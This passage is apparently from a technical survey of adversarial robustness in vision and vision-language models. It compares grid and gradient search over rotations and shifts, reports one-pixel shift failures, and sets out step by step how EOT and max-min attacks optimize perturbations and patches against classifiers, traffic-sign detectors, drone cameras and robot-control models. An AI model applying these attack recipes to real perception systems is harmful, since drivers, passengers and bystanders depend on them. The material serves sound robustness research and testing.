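On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of gradient search reduced accuracy slightly less than a single random transformation did. Gradient search can also make a fragile model look robust. An MNIST model that Engstrom and colleagues had trained to resist small pixel changes had 81% accuracy under gradient search but 1.2% under grid search.

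Gradient search works well for pixel perturbations because a network behaves roughly like the linear model described earlier when pixel changes are small. The gradient at the starting point therefore remains useful, and searches from different starting points tend to reach similarly high losses.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against rotation and shift and found many local peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops. The MNIST plots had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives almost no direction. The angles that fooled the ImageNet model often formed several separate ranges, so a search could stop at a harmless angle between two damaging ranges.

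One reason for the uneven loss is that a small change in a transformation parameter can change the image a lot. In an image 299 pixels wide, a rotation of one degree moves a corner by 3.7 pixels. Edges and textures near the corner then fall on different pixels, so the slope of the loss before the rotation is a poor guide to the loss after it. The small number of parameters probably also matters. With more than 100,000 pixel values to adjust, some direction usually still raises the loss, but with only an angle and two shifts, the search can more easily get stuck at a low local maximum.

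The small number of parameters also makes other methods practical. GeoRobust, from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023), searches over combined rotation, shift and rescaling without using gradients. It divides the parameter range into boxes, tests a point in each, and keeps subdividing the boxes that could still contain the worst transformation. If there is a limit to how fast the loss can change, the search converges on the true worst case.

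In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) compared GeoRobust with gradient search on a system for landing aircraft. A neural network finds the four corners of a runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. They rotated 100 images and counted a position error of more than 1,000 meters as a failure. Gradient search was no better than random sampling, although the angle was the only parameter. GeoRobust found the most failures at every rotation limit from 2 to 30 degrees.

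They then varied the contrast as well, and gradient search did worse than random sampling. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, the median error found by gradient search leveled off at around 500 meters. GeoRobust found a median error above 1,000 meters within two seconds of computation per image.

The gradient search needed a substitute for the usual geometric solver, which has no gradient. The two solvers had similar median errors on 1,000 unaltered images, so the substitution probably does not explain the result. GeoRobust's guarantee fails if the network suddenly switches from one candidate runway to another, which is why Theau and Ducoffe left shifts out of their tests.

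### Cropping, borders and robustness to pixel changes

Rotating or shifting an image pushes some of it out of the frame and leaves empty areas, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. The model might therefore fail because part of the object is missing or because the black areas are unfamiliar.

To test whether lost image content explained the failures, the researchers placed each image on a larger black canvas so that no transformation could cut anything off, and trained new models on the padded images. Grid search still reduced accuracy from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet. The ImageNet result was worse than the 31% without padding, even though the whole image now stayed in the frame. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, accuracy under grid search was 5% when the empty areas were filled by mirroring the image at its edges, compared with 8% when they were filled with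 black. Missing content and black borders therefore can't account for most of the failures.

Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, avoided empty borders by tiling copies of the image into a mosaic, shifting the mosaic and cropping out its center. They tested VGG-16, an older network still common in measures of image quality. Shifts of up to 50 pixels reduced its performance by an average of 9%. This drop is much smaller than those in the grid searches, but it is an average over shifts.

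Training against pixel perturbations didn't help much with rotations and shifts either. Engstrom and colleagues tested models trained on the most damaging small pixel changes that gradient search could find. On CIFAR-10, such a model had 6% accuracy under the grid, compared with 3% for the standard model. On MNIST, it had 1% accuracy, compared with 26% for the standard model. Shifts alone reduced its accuracy to 34% and the standard model's to 90%.

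When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses. A model's robustness to one kind of change is therefore poor evidence of its robustness to the other. Their defenses aimed at rotations and shifts worked considerably better.

### Shifts of a single pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) moved each image by one pixel and checked whether the model's top label changed, without searching for a damaging transformation. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks.

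The result depended heavily on how they prepared the images. In one test, they cut a random square from the photograph, as in ordinary training, and moved the square by one pixel. This changed the label for about 5% to 14% of images, depending on the network. In another, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background of the usual input size and moved it by one pixel. This changed the label for 11% to 29% of images. Filling the background with colors from the photograph, or enlarging the small photograph by one pixel instead of moving it, also changed the label often.

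Shifting an image can change a convolutional network's output, even though the network applies the same filters at every position. This is because most such networks also *subsample*, keeping only some positions from one layer to the next. Suppose a filter responds only at the exact position of a dog's eye, and the next layer keeps only even positions. The response disappears if a shift moves the eye to an odd position. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, reduces the resolution by a factor of 60 in each direction, so the only shifts sure to leave its output unchanged are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, which are one in 3,600.

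Blurring before subsampling helps because it spreads the response over neighboring positions, but the network's nonlinear steps can undo the benefit. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, blurring and subsampling turn a single spike into the values 0, 4, 4, 0. If the spike moves by one position, the values become 1, 6, 1, 0. Both sets add up to 8, so a later layer that adds them gives the same output. But if the network first discards every value below 5, the totals become 0 and 6. In networks that blur before subsampling, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time for the small photographs on a background.

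Azulay and Weiss found that training on random crops teaches a network to ignore shifts mostly for images that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to center their subject and fill the frame with it, so training photographs tend to look this way. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the network's label for photographs that closely resembled training images, but it changed the label nearly 30% of the time for the least typical photographs, even when the images were prepared exactly as in training.

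Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether much larger training sets had solved the problem. The models they tested included OpenCLIP, trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Both turn an image into a list of numbers, called its *representation*, that other programs can use for many tasks.

They imitated a slight turn of the camera by taking a 224 by 224 pixel crop from a slightly larger photograph and moving the crop by one pixel. One row or column left the picture and a new one entered on the opposite side. They used only photographs in which the object stayed fully visible in every crop.

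Shifting a photograph always changes its representation a little, so they needed a way to decide which changes matter. They compared each representation with those of 1,300 other images of the same class, such as other photographs of golf balls, and found the most similar one. If the shifted photograph had a different nearest neighbor than the original, they counted its representation as changed. They measured changes in both the representation and the predicted label, for a random shift and for the worst allowed shift.

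| Share of images changed by a one-pixel shift | Nearest neighbor, random shift | Nearest neighbor, worst shift | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24% | 54% | 6% | 14% |
| OpenCLIP | 18% | 43% | 6% | 15% |
| DINOv2 | 15% | 38% | 2% | 7% |
| AFC | 4% | 10% | 1% | 3% |

Measured by whether an image's nearest neighbor changes, the worst one-pixel shift alters the representation of about 40% of images for OpenCLIP and DINOv2. A random shift does so less than half as often, and label changes are much rarer. The nearest-neighbor measure is very strict. Two of 1,300 golf ball images may be almost equally similar to the original, so a tiny change in the representation can swap which one is nearest. That matters for image similarity search, but much less for recognizing a golf ball.

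The risk of a changed prediction grows with the distance of the shift. If the attacker can choose any shift of up to nine pixels, the predicted label changes for 16% of images with DINOv2.

AFC, the network in the last row of the table, is designed to be unaffected by *cyclic* shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. A real camera doesn't move pixels this way. Under realistic shifts, AFC was much more stable than the other models but no longer perfectly stable.

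More recent designs have extended this approach to transformers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) searched all whole-pixel cyclic shifts of up to six pixels in each direction. Relative to its original level, accuracy under the worst shift fell by 25% and 14% in two ordinary transformers of different sizes, and by 2% and less than 1% in versions that avoid the subsampling problem. These results show that the architecture causes much of the sensitivity, but the AFC results suggest that tests with cyclic shifts overstate robustness to camera movement.

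### Current vision and vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested several such models with eight horizontal shifts of 4 to 16 pixels and with rotations of 30 degrees in each direction. It used cyclic shifts and enlarged the frame for rotations so that nothing was cut off. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on newer models. Both papers measured how often a transformation changed the answer and how many images had at least one changed answer.

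| Changed answers | Shifts: average | Shifts: at least one | Rotations: average | Rotations: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% | 8% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% | 8% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 17% | 8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8% | 24% | 14% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6% | 17% | 12% | 17% |

The last row comes from Wani and colleagues, who used a different set of questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are also several generations old, and their successors may be more stable.

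As with the CIFAR-10 model, GPT-4o's failures are concentrated in some images. If each of eight shifts had an independent 8% chance of changing its answer, about half of the images would have at least one change, but only 19% did. The "at least one" figures are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, because trying eight shifts and two angles is a much coarser search than trying a grid of 775 settings.

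Shifting or rotating an image can correct a model's answer as well as make it wrong. In Wani and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-2B, 694 of 27,944 shifted images changed a correct answer to a wrong one and 618 changed a wrong answer to a correct one, so accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Of 6,986 rotated images, 390 made a correct answer wrong and 262 made a wrong answer correct, for a net loss of 1.8 points.

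An average score can stay the same while many individual answers change. This may explain why *GeoBench* (2025), a geometry benchmark, reports almost unchanged scores for Qwen models after random rotations of up to 20 degrees. That result is good evidence that mild rotation does little harm to average performance, but an attacker cannot learn from it how many problems have a rotation that would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

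Larger models were not more stable in the tests by Wani and colleagues. Accuracy rose from 62% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to 65% for the 4-billion version, but the share of images with at least one changed answer also rose, from 38% to 48%. In the Gemma 3 family, that share was 47% for the smaller model and 67% for the larger one. These totals are weak evidence about transformations alone because they include changes caused by writing text over the image, which had a stronger effect than shifts or rotations.

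The vision component of a model can be stable under one transformation and not another. *What DINO saw* (2026) describes a test in which a simple classifier used DINOv2's representations to mark the objects in an image. The score for overlap between the marked and true regions was 0.762 on unaltered images and 0.760 after a cyclic shift. It fell to 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation and to 0.476 when the image was upside down.

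Familiarity with the content also seems to matter, as it did in Azulay and Weiss's experiments. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), vision-language models handled rescaled English letters almost perfectly but did substantially worse on rescaled characters from Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets. Most models had handled the Omniglot characters well at their original size.

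A new viewpoint is a harder test than a rotated picture because it reveals some parts of an object and hides others. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares how well vision models identify an object's regions from viewpoints far from those in the reference images. DINOv3, DINOv2 and CLIP held up best overall, while SigLIP2 and TIPS became much worse at extreme viewpoints. Even DINOv3 was among the weakest models for coat racks and guitar stands at the most extreme viewpoints. These scores are averages over groups of viewpoints, so a model's score on its single worst view could be much lower.

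### Is a 30-degree rotation small?

One objection to the results of Engstrom and colleagues is that a 30-degree rotation is not a small change. It moves the corner of an ImageNet picture by about 109 pixels, and few people take photographs at that angle. They call it small because a person can still easily recognize the object. A model trained almost entirely on upright photographs may fail on tilted ones because it saw so few in training, and that is less surprising than a failure caused by an invisible pattern.

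The objection is reasonable for the rotation results, but it doesn't apply to the others. With no rotation, the worst shift of at most 24 pixels cut ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 60%. In the experiments with one-pixel shifts, the label changed much less often, but no one could attribute those changes to an unusual view. Fawzi and Frossard had likewise found barely visible transformations that changed the label, at least for a small network.

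Vision-language models pose a further difficulty because rotation can change the correct answer. For example, whether a squirrel is climbing up depends on the orientation of the picture. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated such questions from those that do not depend on orientation, such as whether a man is wearing a gray suit, and tested rotations in steps of 30 degrees through the full circle. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed more often, but many answers to the other questions changed too.

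Whether 30 degrees is a realistic limit depends on the camera. Theau and Ducoffe chose it because airliners rarely bank more steeply in normal operation. They associate up to 5 degrees with light turbulence and ordinary crosswinds, and 20 to 30 degrees with extreme conditions or evasive maneuvers. When the aircraft was less than 2,600 meters from the runway, GeoRobust needed a rotation limit of about 15 degrees to make the system fail on more than 90% of images. At most longer distances, it needed about 30 degrees. A camera fixed to a car would rarely tilt 30 degrees, so the results at small angles and shifts are more relevant there than the worst case over the whole grid.

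## Averaging over random transformations and choosing what to average over

EOT adjusts a perturbation to improve its average effect over many simulated views, so the result depends on which views the attacker simulates and how often.

### The algorithm step by step

Athalye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. The attacker picks a target label, starts from the original image and repeats these steps:

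1. Draw a batch of random transformations from the distribution T.
2. Apply each one to the current altered image and run the results through the model.
3. Score each result by the log-probability of the target label, minus a penalty for visible change.
4. Trace the slope of each score back through the model and the transformation to the pixels of the altered image.
5. Average the slopes over the batch and move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the average score.
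6. Clip any pixel value that has left the valid range, and return to step 1 with new transformations.

Step 4 requires transformations with a usable gradient, such as rotation with bilinear interpolation. If an input pixel contributes 40% of an output pixel's value, it receives 40% of that pixel's gradient. Each round draws new transformations because a perturbation optimized for the same ten views might work only in those ten.

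With x as the original image and x′ as the altered one, the score in step 3 is

ln P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x))

Athalye and colleagues measure the distance in LAB, a color space in which equal distances look about equally different to a person. The number λ sets how heavily visible change is penalized, so raising it makes the perturbation fainter but less effective. A hard limit on the change would be more direct, but the attacker would then need a complicated calculation after each step to bring the image back within the limit.

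When t renders a solid object with texture x in a fixed pose, with fixed lighting and background, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant. The whole rendering is therefore a linear function of the texture:

t(x) = Mx + b

The matrix M contains the weights, and b contains the constants, such as the background.

For example, a texture could have the four values 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, and a picture of the object could have three pixels. The first pixel is a weighted average of the first two texture values, with weights of 70% and 30%, which gives 0.32. The second pixel averages the second and third texture values, which gives 0.50. The third pixel shows a background of 0.90, and the fourth texture value is on the far side of the object.

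Suppose the slopes of the score at the three picture pixels are 1, −2 and 5. The slopes at the texture values are then 0.7, 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.7, −1.0 and 0. The slope of 5 at the background pixel has no effect, because the attacker can't change the background. The last texture value is hidden, so it stays the same until another pose brings it into view.

M and b change with every pose, and computing them is slow. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses and replaced at least eight of them (20%) at each step. If exactly eight change each time, a pose stays in use for five steps on average. This avoids most of the rendering, but random errors in the gradient take longer to cancel out because successive steps share most of their poses.

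### The first simulated results

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception v3, which labels 78% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. For flat images, they used 1,000 photographs, each with a random target label. For solid objects, they paired ten 3D models, including a barrel, a turtle and a taxi, with 20 random target labels each.

| | Flat images | Solid objects |
|---|---|---|
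| Perturbed examples | 1,000 | 200 |
| Random test transformations for each | 1,000 | 100 |
| Views given the target label | 96.4% | 83.4% |
| Standard deviation between examples | 4.4 points | 21.7 points |
| Views given the correct label | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Views given the correct label without a perturbation | 70.0% | 68.8% |

The standard deviation for solid objects is large because the attack worked much less well for some combinations of object and target label than for others. Sampling error explains only a small part of it, since an attack that succeeds 83% of the time has a standard error of about four points over 100 test views.

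Even when the attack on a solid object missed its target label, the model was usually wrong. It gave the correct label in only 1.1% of views, so nearly 99% would count as successes for an untargeted attack. However, the model also misclassified 31% of views of the unaltered objects.

All the test transformations came from the same distribution as the training ones. The results therefore show that a single perturbation can work across a known range of views, but not that the attacker has chosen the right range.

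### Which transformations, and with what weights

For the flat images, the distribution included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, sizes from 0.9 to 1.4 times the original, any shift that kept the image in the frame, small brightness changes and random noise. The solid objects could turn to any angle, but the camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units. When Athalye and colleagues printed two objects, one of them a turtle, they added camera noise, stronger lighting changes and errors of up to 30% in each color channel, because colors varied between prints.

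Later papers use different ranges of transformations. For patches on traffic signs, *The Outline of Deception* uses rotations of up to 15 degrees and scales from 0.9 to 1.1 times the original size. *Vision Transformers* (2025) uses rotations of up to 20 degrees and scales from 0.25 to 1.25. *AdvScene* compares several strengths of EOT, from none to very strong. Some ranges depend on where the attacker expects the camera to be. *VFACamou* (2026), which designs camouflage against drones, simulates cameras in every compass direction but only 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal.

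The attacker also has to decide how many transformations to draw at each step. *The Outline of Deception* uses four, because the computation grows in proportion to the number of draws. The random error in the gradient shrinks only with the square root of that number, so going from four draws to 16 takes four times the computation and halves the error. The paper also averages the correct label's raw score instead of a log-probability, so it gives hard views no extra weight.

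Most of these papers draw each parameter uniformly from its range, so the weight each view gets depends on which parameter is chosen. For example, a sign appears half as large from 20 meters away as from 10, and a quarter as large from 40. A car approaching at constant speed from 40 meters to 10 spends two thirds of the time more than 20 meters away, so drawing distance uniformly gives those views two thirds of the weight. Drawing the sign's apparent size uniformly over the same range of views gives them only one third.

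Drawing transformation parameters independently can also produce combinations that don't occur. If the sign stands four meters to the side of the car's path and faces along the road, the camera's viewing angle is about 6 degrees off-center at 40 meters and 22 degrees at 10 meters. If distance and angle are drawn independently, the attacker optimizes partly for a distant sign viewed at 22 degrees, which never occurs on this car's path.

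A different kind of dependence arises when several images share one transformation. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) attacks models that control robots from camera images. At each update, it draws eight patch locations and uses each one for a batch of four images, because a real sticker stays in one place while the robot takes several pictures. Sharing a location does not change the average that EOT optimizes, since correlation between terms does not affect the mean of their sum, but it makes each estimate noisier than it would be with a separate location for every image. Sharing would change an objective that measured how often the attack fools the model in all four images.

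### Why a wider range costs something

Athalye and colleagues observed that a larger distribution of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation. The earlier example with weights +1, +1, −1, −1 shows why. If each input can change by at most 0.1, the best perturbation for a fixed position raises the score by 0.4, but it doesn't change the score after a shift of one place. The perturbation +0.1, 0, −0.1, 0 raises the score by 0.2 in both positions. To raise it by 0.4 in both, the attacker would have to double the limit to 0.2 per input.

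The two perturbations have the same average effect on the score, so an attacker who averages raw scores has no reason to prefer either, but an attacker who averages log-probabilities prefers the second.

In this example, the task becomes impossible if the shift can be zero, one, two or three places. Shifting a perturbation by two places reverses its effect, so any gain in one position is lost in another. Perturbations survive shifts more easily in deep networks, which respond to many patterns wherever they appear. But Athalye and colleagues point out that a distribution of transformations can be too large for any attack to succeed. For example, no perturbation could survive a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

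In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) measured the tradeoff at a fixed perturbation size. They studied universal perturbations, each a single pattern meant to fool a model on most images, such as a transparent sticker on a camera lens. They transformed the pattern but not the image beneath it. Their score is the share of random transformations after which the pattern still fools the model on more than 60% of test images. The table shows results for ImageNet photographs.

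| Allowed transformations | Ordinary perturbation | Average over random transformations | Xu and Singh's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shifts | 35.9% | 96.1% | 97.1% |
| Rotations up to 20 degrees | 0.0% | 69.9% | 93.2% |
| Rotations up to 10 degrees, with small shifts, shears, rescaling and lighting changes | 0.0% | 63.1% | 86.4% |

Part of the fall in the middle column comes from the optimization, not the transformations. Xu and Singh's method also averages a loss over random transformations, but it keeps updating the perturbation on each batch until the estimated share of successful transformations reaches a threshold. With this method, the gap between small shifts and the full combination shrinks from 33 points to 11.

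To estimate the share, they draw n transformations, where

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / (2ψ²)

The estimate is then within ψ of the true share with probability at least 1 − φ. They set both ψ and φ to 0.05, which requires 738 draws. The guarantee applies only to transformations drawn from the distribution the attacker assumed.

### Patches outside their training range

A patch is a small pattern that completely covers part of a scene, whereas the perturbations above change the whole image slightly. In *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) tested patches under transformations outside the range used to optimize them. They attacked ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, with patches for 100 target labels and tested each patch on 512 images.

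For rotation, Fendley and colleagues varied the training range and then tested the patches at every angle. *Adversarial Machine Learning in the Physical Domain* (Drenkow, Fendley and colleagues, 2021) gives the ranges as running from zero to 180 degrees in either direction, in steps of 18 degrees. Patches trained on wider ranges had a higher average success rate over all angles but a lower peak. Fendley and colleagues suggest that different parts of a patch compete at particular angles, and that a wide range forces a compromise between them.

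Fendley and colleagues found that patch size affected success more than any other factor they tested. Success fell sharply when the patch was less than 30% as wide as the image, or 9% of its area. Patches trained at large sizes worked better at small sizes than patches trained at small sizes worked at large ones, possibly because an attack at high resolution relies less on individual pixels. Since large patches are conspicuous, they also designed semi-transparent ones. Large, faint patches generally did better than small, solid ones with the same average opacity over the whole image.

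The location experiment compared random positions with the positions most and least important to the model's original decision. The table gives the success rates for the 15 target labels in the middle of the ranking.

| Training position | Tested at most important | Tested at random | Tested at least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important | 88.8% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Random | 89.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
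| Least important | 72.9% | 65.3% | 88.5% |

Training a patch at random positions did not lower its success rate when it covered the most important part of the image. At the least important part, its success rate was 12 points lower than that of a patch trained specifically for that position. But the specialized patch lost 19 points at random positions, so it is a good choice only for an attacker who is fairly sure where the patch will go. The target label had a larger effect than either choice. With random positions in both training and testing, the success rate was 95% for the 15 easiest labels and 35% for the 15 hardest.

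In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) extended the tests to three dimensions. They varied roll (turning the patch like a steering wheel), yaw (turning it like an opening door) and distance. They trained patches for 15 target labels and averaged each patch's success over the full range of test poses. The results below are for the five easiest labels and the five of medium difficulty.

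| What varied | Training range, narrowest to widest | Five easiest labels | Five middle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0°, ±45°, ±90°, ±180° | 8%, 49%, 65%, 81% | 6%, 35%, 50%, 49% |
| Yaw | 0°, ±20°, ±40°, ±60° | 34%, 43%, 48%, 52% | 26%, 34%, 45%, 47% |
| Distance | 7, 6–8, 5–9, 4–10 units | 31%, 53%, 56%, 67% | 22%, 41%, 52%, 57% |

The patches trained without roll averaged 8% because they failed after a small turn, although they worked nearly every time when upright. A patch that always worked within 14 degrees of upright and never at other angles would have the same average.

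Geometry limits how much yaw a patch can tolerate. A flat patch turned by 60 degrees appears half as wide, and at 70 degrees about a third as wide, so the camera captures less detail, which training on a wider range of yaws can't restore. Success dropped steeply at around 60 degrees and was zero in almost every case by 70, even for patches trained on yaws of up to 60 degrees.

Lennon and colleagues concluded that wider training ranges generally help and contrasted this with the 2020 results, but both studies found that wider ranges raise the average success rate and lower the peak. Testing uniformly over every angle also favors patches trained that way, and a real camera is rarely upside down. For the middle labels, the patch trained without roll worked almost every time when upright but only 6% of the time on average over all angles, while the patch trained on all angles averaged 49%. If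 the patch trained on all angles has a similar success rate when upright, the patch trained without roll works better if the camera is upright more than about 46% of the time and at a random angle otherwise.

They also trained patches on combinations of yaw and roll and found little interaction between the two, so an attacker could choose the range of each separately, at least for a flat patch. They measured only average success and left the worst case to future work.

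### When the attacker does not know the transformations

An attacker may not know whether an image will be rotated, obscured by fog or compressed. Xu and Singh trained a perturbation on random combinations of three broad types of change, to an image's frequencies, geometry and colors. They used the same score as before to compare it with a perturbation trained only on simulated fog.

| Trained on | Fog | Snow | JPEG compression | Rotation, shift, shear, rescaling and lighting |
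|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad changes | 78.8% | 77.8% | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| Fog | 95.2% | 69.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% |

The perturbation trained on broad changes scored at least 58.3% on every set of transformations tested. It scored 16 points lower on fog than the specialized perturbation, and 28 points lower on the geometric combination than a perturbation trained for it. This looks like a reasonable tradeoff for an attacker who doesn't know which transformations to expect. However, the broad changes include geometric distortions, so the geometric test partly overlapped with the training. All the tests were digital.

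Training on the wrong transformations can be worse than ignoring transformations. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses EOT to protect photographs. The owner adds a faint perturbation that disrupts face-swapping software, and someone who wants to misuse the photograph may blur, compress or crop it to remove the protection. Yao and colleagues measure how closely the swapped face resembles the person in the photograph, so a lower score means better protection.

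The 30 transformations were divided into six categories, with separate categories for training and testing. Lower scores mean stronger protection. On the test categories, EOT with equal weights scored 0.364, while perturbations optimized without any transformations scored 0.335. Unprotected photographs scored 0.507. In another test, perturbations trained on noise gave almost no protection against blur, scoring 0.52 to 0.53, while those trained on blur scored 0.24 to 0.28.

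### Learning or filtering the distribution

Yao and colleagues then replaced the equal weights with learned ones. For each photograph, a second network assigns a probability to every transformation at each of nine strengths. The training procedure draws several sequences of transformations, updates the perturbation by one step with each, and measures the average protection over a chosen validation set. It then raises the probability of the transformations in sequences that did better than average, with a cap to keep any single transformation from being chosen too often.

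When the same 30 transformations were available for training and testing, the learned weights improved the average score from 0.328 to 0.242. The gain was smallest for geometric transformations such as cropping and flipping, where the score went from 0.299 to 0.261. On the unfamiliar test categories, the learned weights scored 0.280, better than both equal weights and no transformations.

These weights reflect how useful each transformation is to train on, not how often it occurs. Blur and noise received high probabilities because perturbations trained on them also resisted other changes, while hue changes received almost none. A max-min attack would instead give the most weight to the transformation that the perturbation currently resists least, whether or not training on it improves resistance to others. Yao and colleagues still have to choose the validation set, which determines what counts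 as good protection.

Defenders can also learn a distribution over transformations. In *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection* (2026), a network learns to choose transformations that raise a plant detector's loss, and the detector trains on the transformed images. This moves the average toward the worst case, because difficult transformations become more common in training.

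*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the simulated transformations to the complexity of the scene when designing patches against infrared cameras. It also avoids some of the averaging by using a panel of 24 units that can switch between patterns, so no single pattern has to work in every setting. In physical tests, fixed patterns succeeded 76.55% of the time on average, and switching raised success to as much as 91.55% in wilderness and urban scenes. The difference probably overstates the benefit of switching, because the first figure is an average and the second is a maximum.

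Another approach is to discard views in which the detector misses the object even without a patch, since they give the attacker little information about how to hide it. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2024) places simulated cameras around an object, keeps only the positions from which a robot's detector finds it with enough confidence, and optimizes the patch over those views.

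For a television monitor, the detector failed in 19% of test views without an attack, 74% with a patch optimized from one view, and 89% with a patch optimized from 20. The comparison supports using several views, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the filter because no patch was trained on 20 unfiltered views. The paper describes 100 new test views, but its exact percentages, such as 19.01% and 89.26%, are impossible with 100 views and match multiples of 1/121. The test may therefore have included the 20 training views, which would make the patch look somewhat better than it is.

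### Boundaries in place of weights

A max-min attack needs no weights, but the limits of the allowed set can decide its result, as the nearly edge-on sixth view did for perturbations A and B. Almost every patch that Lennon and colleagues tested failed completely at a yaw of 70 degrees. If the attacker allows yaws of up to 80 degrees, nearly all of the patches therefore have a worst-case success rate of zero, which gives no reason to choose one over another. With a limit of 50 degrees, the worst-case rate can distinguish between them.

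An average success rate is less sensitive to this boundary. If yaw is distributed uniformly over 180 degrees, 22% of views are more than 70 degrees from head-on. These views lower every patch's average by about the same amount, so the ranking stays mostly unchanged. They can still interfere with the optimization, because a targeted log loss gives heavy weight even to views in which the attack can't succeed.

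The combinations of transformations matter as well as the individual limits. Suppose an attacker sets separate ranges for rotation, distance, brightness, blur and noise. A random draw falls in the outermost tenth of all five ranges about once in 100,000 tries, so an EOT attack with eight draws per step would sample such a view about once in 12,500 steps. A max-min attack that searches the same ranges may settle on that view and make the perturbation less effective on all the others. An attacker using max-min therefore has to decide in advance whether a camera could ever see such a view. For the roadside sign, this means excluding steep angles at long distances, whereas an attacker using EOT could just make them rare.

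## Experiments that build attacks with both objectives and compare them

A fair test of EOT against a max-min attack would keep the model, transformations, perturbation limit and amount of computation the same and change only how the attack combines the views. Wang and colleagues came closest to this, but they used only digital images.

### Weights that follow the hardest transformation

Wang and colleagues give a weight to each of K types of transformation. Let Fᵢ(d) be the average attack loss of perturbation d over type i, which is low when the attack succeeds. The problem is

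minimize over d: the maximum, over weights w, of Σ wᵢ·Fᵢ(d) − (γ/2)·Σ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. With the first sum alone, maximizing over the weights would put all the weight on the type with the highest loss. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes the optimization unstable, so the second sum penalizes unequal weights. As γ approaches 0, only the worst type counts. As γ grows, every weight approaches 1/K and the attack approaches EOT with equally likely types.

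For a fixed perturbation, the best weights are

wᵢ = 1/K + (Fᵢ − average of F)/γ

as long as none of them is negative. In the main experiment, K is 6 and γ is 10. If the loss is 2 higher for one type than for the other five, that type's weight rises from 17% to 33%. If the loss is at least 10 higher, that type gets all the weight.

The algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed, move the perturbation one gradient step to lower the weighted loss, and clip it to the allowed size.
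2. Keep the perturbation fixed and move the weights one step toward the values in the formula, so that types with above-average losses count for more.

With the settings in the main experiment, each round covers a tenth of the remaining distance to those values, so twenty rounds would cover about 88% of the original distance if the losses stayed constant. The two attacks need about the same amount of computation, because EOT computes the same six gradients and adjusting six weights adds almost nothing.

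### Six versions of each image

Wang and colleagues tested four small networks on CIFAR-10. Each image had six versions: the original, a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a brightness change, a gamma correction (which also alters brightness) and an enlarged central crop. Both attacks took 20 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of images misclassified under EOT, then under the max-min attack. The last column is *group success*, the share of images on which the attack works in all six versions.

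| Network | Original version | Hardest version | Average of the six | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 89.2% → 87.9% | 78.1% → 82.0% | 85.1% → 85.7% | 55.9% → 60.0% |
| All-CNN | 94.5% → 93.8% | 84.1% → 88.0% | 91.1% → 91.8% | 72.2% → 77.4% |
| LeNet | 92.3% → 91.5% | 78.1% → 85.3% | 87.3% → 88.6% | 56.5% → 63.6% |
| LeNetV2 | 92.0% → 90.8% | 79.5% → 86.8% | 87.7% → 89.0% | 61.1% → 67.5% |

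Group success rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, with an average gain of 5.7 points. The paper's headline improvement of 9.39% is the relative increase. If the test used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, as a related experiment did, the standard error of each rate is at most half a point, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

The networks' accuracy on unaltered images was only 55% to 84%. The success rates are 100% minus accuracy, so they appear to include images that the network would have misclassified without any attack. This raises the rates for both methods but does not favor either one.

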